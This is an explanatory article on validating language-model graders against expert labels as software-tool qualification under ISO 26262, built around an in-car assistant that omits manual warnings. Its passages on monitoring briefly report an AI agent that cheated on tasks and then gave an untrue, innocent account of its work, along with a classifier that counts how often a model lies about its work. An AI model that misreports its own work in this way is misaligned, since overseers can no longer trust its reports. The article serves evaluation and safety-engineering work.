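# Validating language-model graders against human labels as tool qualification

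## What a language-model grader is and when it counts as a tool

A language-model grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a language model that judges the outputs of another AI system, the graded model. Developers use graders to test chatbots, coding agents and other systems that produce free text, because simple programs can't distinguish good free-text answers from bad ones. They report the grader's verdicts as failure rates or scores, and use some of these numbers to argue that a system is safe enough to release.

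If the grader is wrong, the results based on its judgments are wrong too. To show that a grader works, developers usually run a validation study. Human experts label a sample of outputs (the reference set), the grader judges the same sample, and the developers compare its judgments with the human labels. Car engineers face a similar problem with their software tools, and ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, has rules for establishing confidence in a tool before safety work relies on it.

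### What goes in and what comes out

A grader needs at least an output and a rubric, a written instruction on what to look for and how to answer. Most graders also receive the request that led to the output, and many receive something to check the output against. In *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*, Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025) built graders for CarExpert, a BMW assistant that answers drivers' questions from the owner's manual. Each grader received CarExpert's answer and the manual passages CarExpert had retrieved. For factual consistency, the rubric required every piece of information in the answer to appear in those passages.

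A grader's inputs limit which errors it can catch. Given the retrieved passages, it can detect an invented claim but not the omission of a relevant warning from a page of the manual that CarExpert never retrieved. Reference material can also change the verdicts a great deal. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of graders, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a grader on ten maths questions, running each twice with the order of the answers swapped. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and the grading prompt included that solution as a reference.

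Zheng and colleagues described graders that score a single answer and graders that compare two answers and either pick the better one or declare a tie. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes five types of output: a binary verdict such as pass or fail, a preference between two outputs, a rating on a short scale such as 1 to 5, a continuous score, and a verdict with an extra option for cases that the grader cannot assess. The type of output determines which statistics make sense for comparing the grader with people.

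Developers often use a cut-off to convert a grader's scores into a yes-or-no verdict. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, describe a framework from BMW and the Technical University of Munich that searches for requests on which an assistant fails. The search needs a measure of how close each response is to failing, so for one of their systems, a navigation assistant, they gave each response two scores between 0 and 1 and counted it as a failure if either fell below 0.75. In its safety reporting, Anthropic has a judge model score transcripts from 1 to 10 and publishes the share that score 6 or higher, according to a passage from its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Moving the cut-off changes which outputs fail even if the model behind the scores stays the same, so the cut-off is part of the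 grader.

The prompt and the settings are also part of the grader. In tests by Giebisch and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo with a plain prompt matched the experts' consistency labels on 82.5% of CarExpert's answers at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and on 69.9% at temperature 0.6. When instructed to work through the passages step by step before answering, the same model matched only 22.3% at temperature 0. A validation result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and particular settings, not to "GPT-3.5-turbo" in general.

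### Why developers use graders

Older automatic measures, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count how many words or phrases an output shares with a reference text. They work poorly on free text because an answer can score well by repeating nearly every word of a manual entry, even if it leaves out a "not" and reverses the meaning.

People can read for meaning, but they are slow and expensive, and the work may require specialists. Giebisch and colleagues judged it generally impractical for engineers to find an assistant's factual errors by hand because of the time and vehicle knowledge required. Sorokin and colleagues ran more than 234,000 tests in the STELLAR experiments, too many to label by hand. In the human part of their navigation study, ten BMW participants rated 30 answers each, producing 300 annotations.

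Price and speed also influence which grader a developer picks. On the navigation task, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human labels, with an F1 score of 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a grader's flags that are right with the share of faults it finds. Sorokin and colleagues instead chose GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.71, because it better balanced accuracy, delay and cost. That is a reasonable choice for a search that makes thousands of calls.

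The practice got much of its early support from the agreement figures in the 2023 study. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. On the first part of each question, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with humans was 66% and agreement between humans was 63%, where chance would give 33%.

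This result is real but easy to overinterpret. The 85% covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, because the rest involved a tie or a verdict that changed when the two answers were swapped. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. Most importantly, the study measured preferences, and a voter who prefers one answer to another has not checked either for a dangerous omission. The paper states that it "largely neglects safety". It predicts that similar methods would work for harmlessness with a different prompt, but it did not test this.

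Developers have since used graders in safety work anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September, includes an audit with about 4,100 simulated sessions per model. An investigator model probes the model under study, and a separate judge model then reads each transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, many of them kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and treats them as useful mainly for comparing models. Even so, the audit is one of the main pieces of evidence in its alignment assessment.

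### When a grader becomes a test tool

Software testers use the word *oracle* for whatever decides whether a test has passed. In ordinary software, the oracle may be a line of code that compares a result with the expected number. In tests of a free-text assistant, the oracle is the grader.

A grader used as an oracle can err in two ways. If it flags a sound answer, an engineer looks into the alleged failure, finds nothing wrong and loses some time. If it passes a faulty answer, the transcript is filed with the passed tests, and nobody has a reason to open it again.

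People tend to check the runs that a grader flags, as an episode from November 2026 shows. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks and skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating. The flags looked like false positives at first because Claude Fable 5.2 had given an innocent account of its solutions, but a closer look showed that the account was untrue and the model had cheated. Reading the flagged runs was enough to settle whether the flags were right, but it could not reveal runs where an agent cheated and the grader missed it.

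Some developers deliberately accept misses. Anthropic uses a classifier that flags only clear-cut cases to count how often a model lies about its own work during training. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes in a set of training environments that several models shared. Such a strict classifier raises few false alarms, which helps when comparing models. However, 0.18% probably underestimates how often the model lies, and we can't tell by how much from the figure alone.

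Whether a grader counts as a tool in the safety engineer's sense depends on how people use its verdicts. If a developer reads every transcript and uses the grader only to set the reading order, a miss does almost no harm. If the developer reads only the flagged transcripts and counts the rest as evidence of safety, the grader has replaced a human inspector. ISO 26262 classifies tools similarly, by whether a malfunction could let a safety-related error through and whether a later step would catch it.

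A carmaker's road tests and customer complaints can catch some of the faults that a grader misses, but they are poorly suited to catching a missing safety warning. A driver who never heard the warning would not know to complain.

### The worked example: an assistant that omits warnings

*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) reports on a competition held at the DeepTest workshop in April 2026. Four teams entered programs that generate drivers' questions, aiming to find ones that an in-car assistant answers without a warning that the manual contains. For instance, a driver might ask how to switch on adaptive cruise control in bad weather and get the steps without the caution that weather can obstruct the system. The programs ran against an open-source assistant and an industrial one from BMW, each with the manuals of two vehicles.

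A language model graded every test from the driver's question, the assistant's answer and the text of the warning. It returned 1 if the answer mentioned the warning where necessary, or if the question had nothing to do with the warning, and 0 otherwise. To choose the grader, Sorokin and colleagues tried several models on 1,000 pairs of questions and answers that GPT-4o had generated and people had validated. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the best overall, with an F1 score of 0.824, a time of 0.88 seconds per verdict and a cost of 20 cents per thousand verdicts.

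An F1 score may be enough for a competition, but an engineer making a safety argument would also want to know how often the grader misses faults and how often its flags are wrong. If the faults are omissions, an F1 of 0.824 could come from a grader that misses about 27% of them and is right in 95% of its flags, or from one that misses 5% and is right in only 73% of its flags.

A simplified version of this task, with invented figures, is the worked example from here on. A grader reads transcripts of an in-car assistant. It has the relevant warnings from the car manual, and it flags each transcript in which the assistant omits one. Experts have labelled a reference set of 300 transcripts and found omissions in 100 and sound answers in 200. The grader flags 90 of the 100 omissions and, wrongly, 4 of the 200 sound answers. A *confusion matrix* sets out the four possible outcomes:

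| | Experts: omission | Experts: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Grader passes | 10 | 196 | 206 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 300 |

A *positive* is a transcript that has the fault, which here is an omission. *Sensitivity* is the share of positives that the grader flags. It flags 90 of 100, so its sensitivity is 90%, and the other 10 are misses. *Specificity* is the share of sound answers that the grader passes. It passes 196 of 200, so its specificity is 98%, and the other 4 are false alarms. Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two rates but takes a correct answer as the positive, so its "sensitivity" corresponds to specificity here.

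The grader agrees with the experts on 286 of 300 transcripts, an accuracy of 95.3%. If the 10 and the 4 in the table were exchanged, the accuracy would still be 95.3%, but the grader would miss 4 omissions out of 94 instead of 10 out of 100. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the exchange leaves every symmetric statistic unchanged, including Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance. These statistics therefore cannot distinguish a grader that misses faults from one that raises too many alarms. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the whole matrix, or at least the rates for each kind of error.

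The last of the basic quantities, *prevalence*, is the share of transcripts that truly contain an omission. It does not depend on the grader's skill. In the reference set it is one third, because whoever built the set wanted plenty of omissions to test on. In other sets it could be almost anything. In the DeepTest competition, which used the same BMW assistant, underlying model and manual throughout, the grader marked 15% of the tests from one team's program as failures and 45% of those from another's, because the programs asked different questions.

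Suppose the assistant in the worked example omits a warning in 2% of ordinary conversations, and the grader reads 10,000 of them with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. It flags 180 of the 200 omissions, along with 2% of the 9,800 sound answers, which adds 196 false alarms. The 376 flags give an apparent failure rate of 3.8%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of them are wrong. An engineer who reads all 376 can remove the false alarms, but the 20 omissions that the grader missed remain among the 9,624 transcripts it passed.

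## What ISO 26262 requires of a software tool

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in these systems. Engineers give each safety goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, and the requirements grow stricter towards D. The rules on tools are in Part 8, *Supporting processes*, of the second edition (ISO, 2018), under clause 11, "Confidence in the use of software tools".

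*Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (Conrad, Sandmann and Munier, 2011) gives two conditions that must both hold for the standard's clause on software tools to apply. An activity that the standard requires must rely on the tool working correctly, and nobody fully examines or verifies the tool's relevant outputs. If an engineer recalculates every result of a spreadsheet by hand, the clause does not apply to the spreadsheet.

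Tools can do harm by putting a defect into a product or by failing to find one already there. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) gives a compiler as an example of the first, since it translates source code into the instructions a processor runs. An example of the second is a program that checks source code against MISRA C, a set of rules for writing C in critical systems. Like the MISRA checker, a grader changes nothing in the car, but people may rely on it to find faults.

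### Planning the use

Clause 11 starts with a plan. According to Bagnara, the plan covers the tool's identity, configuration, use case and operating environment, the highest ASIL involved, and the qualification methods. For the grader in the worked example, the identity would be an exact model version, and the configuration would include the rubric, the temperature and any cut-off. The use case would be to flag transcripts in which the assistant omits a warning from the manual.

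The user also needs some information about the tool before evaluating it. *Tool Validation* (Wildmoser, 2013), a tutorial from the tool-qualification company Validas, lists a description of the tool's features, a user manual, the tool's known malfunctions, the measures for detecting them, and the tool's behaviour under anomalous operating conditions. A carmaker could write most of this for its own grader but would depend on the model's supplier for the rest.

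The plan has to be this specific because small configuration changes can alter what a tool does. Bagnara counts 112 points on which the 1999 C standard leaves the behaviour to the compiler. With at least two options for each, C has more than 2<sup>112</sup> possible dialects, or about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Changing one compiler option can leave a MISRA checker analysing the wrong code. The CarExpert tests showed, through the effect of a changed prompt on GPT-3.5-turbo, that graders are at least as sensitive.

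The ASIL in the plan comes from the carmaker's hazard analysis, and the right ASIL for an assistant that answers questions about the manual is not obvious. ISO excludes the "nominal performance" of vehicle systems from the scope of Part 8, so engineers could disagree about whether an omitted warning is a malfunction of the car or just a poor answer. If the carmaker assigns no ASIL to the assistant, clause 11 probably doesn't bind the carmaker, though it could still use the method.

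### Tool impact, error detection and the confidence level

The next step is to classify the tool on two questions. *Tool impact* (TI) concerns whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. If it could do neither, the tool is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2. *Tool error detection* (TD) concerns the rest of the development process, and how confident the engineers can be that it will prevent or catch the malfunction. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium, and TD3 for low or unknown. Together they give the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

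| | TD1 (high) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (low or unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no possible effect) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (possible effect) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 tools do.

Authors describe this scale in opposite words. Bagnara labels TCL1 "low confidence" and TCL3 "high confidence", meaning the confidence the user must have in the tool. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* calls TCL1 the "highest confidence level", because tool errors are unlikely to go undetected. Both descriptions fit the same table. The number is a safer guide than the adjectives, since a higher number means more qualification work.

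Each use of a tool is rated separately, so one program can have several ratings. *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a presentation by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, recommends listing each use case with its inputs and outputs and deriving the possible failures from them. Engineers then determine the TI by tracing the effect of each failure, and the TD by looking for reviews, tests or other steps that would catch it. TÜV SÜD assigns TI2 to all tools that test or validate the product.

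By that rule, a grader used in safety testing is TI2 even though it never modifies the car's software. A grader with no role in a safety argument can be TI1. In the DeepTest competition, Sorokin and colleagues used the grader's verdicts to rank programs that search for failures. The best program scored 0.59 overall and the runner-up 0.57, so a few wrong verdicts might have changed the winner. Wrong verdicts could have let a fault into a car only if BMW had also relied on them to clear the assistant for release.

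### Which level the example grader gets

Suppose the carmaker uses the example grader on the 10,000 ordinary conversations, and engineers read only the 376 flagged transcripts and count the rest as evidence of safety. A false alarm is then TD1, because the engineer reading the transcript will usually notice it. A miss is TD3, because no later step checks the passed transcripts for the 20 omissions. The rating has to be based on the failure that is harder to catch, so the grader is rated TCL3.

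A Validas article on tool qualification for high-risk AI reaches the same conclusion for AI development in general. It typically puts tools that train a model in TCL1, if independent checks of the trained model would expose the tools' errors. Tools that decide whether the model is good enough typically fall in TCL3, because their errors can hide real defects.

The carmaker can lower the grader's tool confidence level without changing the grader. TÜV SÜD shows how a TCL3 tool moves to TCL1 when better detection in the surrounding process changes its rating from TD3 to TD1, while its impact stays at TI2. For the grader, engineers would have to read all 10,000 transcripts and use the flags only to decide which to read first. At three minutes per transcript, that takes 500 hours, compared with about 19 hours for the flagged ones. Validas points out that when checking takes this much time, reaching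 TCL1 can be more expensive than qualifying the tool.

A spot check takes less work but catches few of the grader's misses. If engineers read a random 500 of the passed transcripts, each of the 20 omissions has a 5% chance of being in the sample. On average the engineers will find one, and about a third of the time they will find none. The definitions of the TD classes contain no percentages, but a 5% chance of detection would be hard to call even medium confidence. A spot check is better at exposing a grader that has got much worse. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the passed transcripts would contain 100 omissions, and a sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one.

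NVIDIA engineers have classified a tool similar to this grader. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe a language-model reviewer that checks written software requirements for DriveOS, the company's vehicle software platform. Engineers decide what to do with its findings, and it can't edit the requirements. They divide the reviewer's operation into eight phases, from start-up to storing results, and trace how an error in each could spread. They warn that a false negative could leave an error in the requirements hidden until late in development, and they tune the reviewer to miss as little as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

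They rate the reviewer TI2 and TD1 and expect it to be classified as TCL1. The rating relies on safeguards inside the tool, rules for its users, and later development steps that would catch a missed defect. It also carries the restriction that the reviewer must not be the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

The human review is the weak point. Di Miscio and Saracino justify automation by estimating that there are tens of millions of document pairs to compare, which would take tens of thousands of engineering days by hand. If people can't review all of those pairs, TD1 depends mostly on the later steps, and someone would have to show that those steps catch what the reviewer misses. Di Miscio and Saracino also list automation bias and complacency among the risks. An engineer who sees "no defect found" before reading a requirement may read it less carefully, and people could do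 the same with transcripts that a grader has already passed.

### Choosing a qualification method

For a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, the standard lists four qualification methods and rates each one by ASIL. "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended. TÜV SÜD reproduces the ratings from the first edition, of 2011:

| Method | TCL2: A | B | C | D | TCL3: A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
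| Increased confidence from use (11.4.7) | ++ | ++ | ++ | + | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Evaluation of the tool development process (11.4.8) | ++ | ++ | ++ | + | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Validation of the software tool (11.4.9) | + | + | + | ++ | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | + | + | + | ++ | + | + | ++ | ++ |

Bagnara gives the same ratings from the 2018 edition for TCL3 at ASIL C and D. The TCL2 and TCL3 halves of the table differ only at ASIL C, where validation and development under a safety standard are preferred for TCL3 but not for TCL2.

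The four methods are alternatives. ISO 26262 requires an appropriate combination and a rationale for it, and allows a single method if the rationale supports that choice. Engineers should prefer the methods with the higher rating, but they can also use a method rated "+" or one that the table does not list.

*Increased confidence from use* relies on a tool's track record. TÜV SÜD interprets it as requiring the same purpose and use cases, a comparable environment, an unchanged specification, enough data and a systematic record of known errors. It warns that tools often change. *Evaluation of the development process* means assessing how the supplier built the tool, which includes an audit and a further audit for new versions. *Development in accordance with a safety standard* is for tools whose makers followed such a standard from the start. No safety standard fully applies to tools, so the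 maker selects the relevant parts of one.

These three methods are poorly suited to a grader that runs on a commercial language model. A carmaker has no track record with a rubric it has just written, and a new version of the model would interrupt any record it had begun to build. The carmaker would also struggle to audit how the supplier trained the model. Validation needs only access to the tool and a set of tests that matches the use case. That makes it the most practical choice even at ASIL A and B, where the table recommends a track record or an audit more strongly, though the carmaker would have to explain that choice in its rationale.

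Engineers have made the same choice for conventional tools they did not build. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a project in which the team treated an existing verification tool for safety-critical software as a black box and qualified it with a set of tests. They considered a subset of the possible cases sufficient to demonstrate the tool's accuracy.

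### The three demands of tool validation

To validate a tool under subclause 11.4.9, the user must show that it meets its specified requirements, analyse its malfunctions and their consequences, and examine how it responds to anomalous operating conditions.

Nobody can show that a tool meets its requirements unless those requirements are written down. A *malfunction* is an output that departs from them, so a test can't detect one without a specification. For compilers and MISRA checkers, anyone can look up what the correct output would be. Bagnara traces the tests for a compiler to the official definition of C or C++, and the tests for a checker to that definition and the MISRA rules.

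According to Bagnara, the tests must run in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration the user will have in production. Bagnara gives the example of a seven-line C function. Without optimisation, the compiler produces code that a single test exercises completely. With strong optimisation, it produces much longer code, and the same test leaves parts of it unexercised.

Validation requires more than a pass rate. For each malfunction, the user has to work out how it could affect the product and how to avoid or detect it. A flawed tool can still qualify, such as a compiler that mishandles one rare construct, if the programmers avoid that construct.

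Anomalous operating conditions are situations outside normal use, such as a shortage of memory. A tool that stops with a clear error message in these conditions is much less dangerous than one that continues and produces a plausible but wrong result.

Wildmoser counts at least 15 requirements in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 that bear directly or indirectly on tool validation. Some concern the test cases, and others concern how engineers develop and apply the test suite. Comparing a grader's output with human labels could be part of such a validation, but it does not meet all of these requirements by itself.

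### How engineers validate a compiler

Wildmoser's tutorial starts with the *potential failures* identified in the tool's classification. In the main example, a compiler builds a program that tests a car's software. Someone may run the compiler with the wrong options, but inspecting the log file reliably catches this, so the failure is TD1 and needs no further work. The compiled test program may also behave differently from its source code, and no other step is likely to reveal that.

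The remaining failure becomes a *validation goal*, which is to show that the compiler does not produce such a program in practice. This is narrower than showing that the compiler works, and the engineers narrow it further by looking at what they compile. The test program in the example uses only arithmetic on decimal numbers and calls to functions with no inputs or outputs, so the engineers need to qualify the compiler only for those constructs, as long as nobody uses it for others. Wildmoser recommends scanning real files, counting the constructs and agreeing with users on a list of permitted ones.

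Even a small part of C allows an unlimited number of programs, so the engineers divide the possible inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups whose members should all trigger the same failures. One way is to choose yes-or-no properties. For example, asking whether a program contains addition, subtraction, multiplication or division gives 16 classes, one for each combination of the four operations. Choosing the right properties is difficult, because a class is useful only if the engineers can learn something about its other members by testing one.

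*End criteria* define when there are enough tests. The engineers set them in the qualification plan, before they write the test suite, and choose different ones for different kinds of test:

- For single constructs, there must be at least one test of each.
- For combinations, there must be at least one test of every meaningful pair and one test that contains all the constructs.
- For randomly generated programs, there must be a set number of a given size and a tenth as many that are ten times larger.
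- For error guessing, in which engineers work backwards from a failure to inputs that might cause it, there must be at least one test of each critical situation that they identify.

To cover anomalous conditions, they repeat the tests with little memory, a slow processor, a damaged installation, or several copies of the compiler running at once.

Each test ends in a pass, a fail or an error. An engineer has to explain every fail or error by establishing whether the compiler malfunctioned or the result has another cause. One defect can also make many tests fail. This analysis is the laborious part, and Wildmoser sums up Validas's experience as "Generating 10 million tests is easy, analyzing 1000 FAILs is not!" Confirmed malfunctions go into the qualification report with suggestions for avoiding or detecting them. Depending on the results, users may work with the tool freely, under constraints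 or not at all.

Bagnara expects a test suite to need thousands of tests for a MISRA checker and tens of thousands for a compiler, and suggests that users buy the tests as part of a qualification kit. A good kit can cut the effort by a factor of ten to a hundred. No vendor could supply a complete kit for the example grader, because the carmaker wrote the rubric and the test cases depend on the carmaker's manual.

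Validas applies the compiler approach to an AI evaluation tool, a program that calculates a model's accuracy. The program's inputs are the four counts of a confusion matrix, which engineers can divide into equivalence classes, including cases in which some counts are zero. This works because arithmetic determines the correct answer. The tests show that the program calculates accuracy correctly, but not that the grader sorted the model's outputs into the right cells.

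### Documentation and review

Under Clause 11, a *software tool criteria evaluation report* records the tool's classification and the reasoning about impact and detection behind it. If the tool needs qualification, a *software tool qualification report* follows. Wildmoser's outline for this second report includes the tool's exact identity, configuration and environment, the highest TCL and ASIL that the qualification covers, the people who did the work, the methods and their results, and any malfunctions or limits on use. In Bagnara's description, the process ends with a confirmation review by an independent party.

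A TCL1 tool also needs documentation if its rating depends on people catching its errors. Validas recommends that the tool's safety manual list every check the user must perform, because the rating is no longer justified if the user skips them. For the example grader, the manual would have to include an instruction such as "read every transcript, including those that the grader passed", and the engineers would have to follow it even when a deadline is close.

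Clause 11 also lets users rely on a classification or qualification that somebody else has carried out, provided they confirm that it is valid for the planned use. Suppliers often advertise certificates for this purpose, but their worth is disputed. TÜV SÜD offers certified tools as an alternative to qualification by the user. Bagnara, who is also chief technology officer of the tool company BUGSENG, calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax, because a tool can be qualified only in the context of its actual use and the user remains responsible. The two positions differ less in practice, since TÜV SÜD limits a certificate to particular versions, expects users to follow the manual and requires a separate classification for any use the manual does not list. Under either view, a certificate for a general-purpose language model would not cover a carmaker's own rubric.

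### The current edition and the rules for AI

The 2018 edition is still in force. ISO marked it for revision in July 2024, and the third edition is now a draft international standard. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the new Part 8 on October 14, 2026, so voting should run until early January 2027. British readers have been able to comment since the same day, according to BSI's national committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*. The draft's scope still includes confidence in the use of software tools, but the details of clause 11 could change before publication. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication no earlier than 2027 and listed updates for artificial intelligence among the topics to cover.

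A separate publicly available specification (PAS), ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, tailors and extends ISO 26262 for AI systems inside the vehicle. It might cover the assistant in the worked example if the carmaker treats the assistant as safety-related. The grader, however, is a software tool, and ISO (2024) writes in the scope statement that the document "does not provide specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods."

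The title of clause 15 in the same specification refers to confidence in "AI development frameworks and software tools used for AI model development", and one part of the clause covers tools that support the AI safety lifecycle. A grader that evaluates an in-car assistant seems to serve that purpose. But ISO addresses the specification to AI that performs a vehicle function or acts as a safety mechanism, and a grader on a developer's server does neither. An engineer might therefore apply clause 15 to the grader as a testing tool and still find no guidance specific to tools that are language models.

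This may change too, because ISO has marked the specification for revision. BSI lists two successors that are still at the proposal stage, ISO 8800-1 on definitions and concepts and ISO 8800-2 on general requirements. Until more specific guidance appears, a carmaker that wants to qualify a grader has to start from clause 11 and decide for itself what counts as a specified requirement, a malfunction or an anomalous operating condition for a language model.

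## Building the human-labelled reference set

A third of the 300 transcripts in the example reference set omit a warning, compared with 2% of ordinary conversations, so the carmaker can't have picked the transcripts at random. The meaning of the grader's 90% sensitivity depends on how the carmaker found those 100 omissions and how the experts labelled them.

### Which outputs to sample

A random sample of ordinary conversations keeps the natural prevalence of failures, so it suits a carmaker that wants to know how often the assistant fails. It is poor for measuring sensitivity, because 300 random transcripts would contain only about six omissions, and one extra miss would lower the measured sensitivity by 17 percentage points. To collect 100 omissions this way, an expert would have to read about 5,000 transcripts, which would take 250 hours at three minutes each.

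Research datasets can be just as lopsided. SummEval is a collection of machine-written summaries that people scored from 1 to 5. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 89% of the human scores for consistency with the source text are 5s. A grader that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would match 89% of those scores.

An *enriched* sample contains more positives than ordinary use would produce. In the example, the simplest way to get one is to sample only conversations about features that have a warning in the manual. The assistant can't omit a warning that doesn't exist, so this filter excludes no omissions. If a fifth of all conversations concern such features, 10% of that fifth contain an omission, and the experts will find 100 in about 1,000 transcripts. The carmaker could also use programs that search for questions the assistant answers badly,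 like those in the DeepTest competition, or delete the warnings from sound answers. Deletion is easy and leaves no doubt about the label, but the assistant's own omissions may look different. The assistant might give half of a warning, or the wrong one, which could be harder for a grader to detect than a missing sentence.

Enrichment distorts every figure that depends on prevalence, such as the share of the grader's flags that are correct. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on prevalence, but they depend on which positives and negatives are in the set. If all 200 sound answers come from conversations where a warning applies, the set contains no easy negatives, such as a question about the radio. The grader's specificity in ordinary use might then be higher than 98%.

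The grader's own flags are a poor source of positives. Suppose experts label the 376 flagged transcripts from the earlier example, which include 180 omissions, and a random 500 of the 9,624 passed ones, which on average include one. If they simply pool the two groups, the grader seems to have caught 180 of 181 omissions, a sensitivity of 99.4%. Weighting removes this bias. Each passed transcript in the sample represents about 19, so the one miss counts as 19 and the estimate returns to about 90%. But the estimate now depends heavily on a single transcript. It would be 82% with two misses in the sample and 100% with none.

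Negatives need labels as well. *VeriPhy* (2026) describes a system that checks AI-generated videos for physical errors. It uses a dataset of 9,569 clips, and people had reported at least one physical glitch in 8,745 of them. Nobody had verified that the remaining 824 were free of glitches, so the dataset can't be used to measure any evaluator's false-alarm rate. A carmaker would have the same problem if it collected omissions from incident reports and assumed that every other transcript was sound.

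### Who labels, and what they do

Labelling can require very narrow expertise. When Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six physics benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they matched each problem to a physicist from its subfield. On one benchmark they could check only 56 of 70 problems, partly because they lacked the right specialists. For the in-car assistant, the carmaker probably needs both a technical writer, who knows which warnings the manual contains, and an engineer who works on the feature and knows which of those warnings matter in the situation the driver describes.

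Many published studies use few experts or none. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, searched six databases up to January 2026 and included 49 studies of graders in healthcare. The median number of human evaluators was two. Thirteen studies used none, and among the other 36 the median was three:

| Human evaluators | Studies (of 49) |
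|---|---|
| 20 or more | 5 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| None | 13 |

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, had the largest panel, with 262 physicians. The evaluators that studies described ranged from graduate students to specialists with decades of experience, and six studies gave no credentials. A large panel doesn't guarantee many opinions per item, since its members can divide the items among themselves.

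Li and colleagues distinguish three forms of expert involvement. In *reference standard creation*, experts write or annotate the correct result, and the researchers compare the grader's scores with it. In *direct rating*, experts score the same outputs as the grader, and the researchers calculate agreement. In *post-hoc review*, experts review a sample of the grader's verdicts and judge their overall quality, without comparing item by item. Li and colleagues rate reference standard creation the strongest because it gives an independent point of comparison. They argue that the other two mix up the grader's reliability with the difficulty of the task.

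There is little difference between the first two forms. An expert who reads a transcript and marks it "omission" or "sound" is rating the same output as the grader, even if the carmaker later treats the mark as the reference. The carmaker can get closer to the strongest form by having the experts read each driver's question and list the warnings a good answer must include before anyone sees the assistant's answers. The experts then label each answer by checking it against that list, so a fluent answer is less likely to persuade them that nothing is missing.

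The experts should have the whole manual, even if the grader gets only a few passages. Otherwise they can miss the same omissions as the grader, and the study will count the grader's errors as correct verdicts.

The number of experts who should read each transcript depends on how they combine their labels. Suppose each expert overlooks one omission in ten and never reports one that isn't there. A single expert would then miss 10 of 100 omissions. If three experts read everything and the majority decides, they miss about 3. If two experts read everything and a third settles their disputes, they miss only about 1, because both readers have to overlook it. The second arrangement also takes about 31 hours for 300 transcripts instead of 45. It assumes that the third expert decides correctly once one of the others has pointed out the omission, and that the experts' oversights are independent. If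 an omitted warning is in a chapter where nobody would look for it, all of them may miss the omission.

### Keeping the experts blind to the grader

Asking experts to confirm or correct the grader's verdict may bias their labels towards it without saving time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment on subjective labelling tasks with 410 crowdworkers, some of whom saw a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but they became more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against those labels, its F1 rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

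A model's suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Some of that shift may be real improvement, since the suggestions can include things the annotators overlooked. But labels influenced by a model can't serve as an independent test of that model.

Human labelling can use a model's suggestions without losing its independence. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of classifying speakers' attributes from text in several languages, annotators recorded their own judgements before they saw the model's. An expert then reviewed the disagreements, and the resulting labels became the reference. The model had found some cases that the annotators missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian".

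This order protects the first judgements, but an adjudicator who knows which verdict came from the model may still lean towards it at the last step. In the example, the experts can settle the disputes among themselves and freeze the labels before anyone runs the grader. If they later reopen a label because the grader disagreed, they should keep the original and report results against both versions.

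### When experts disagree

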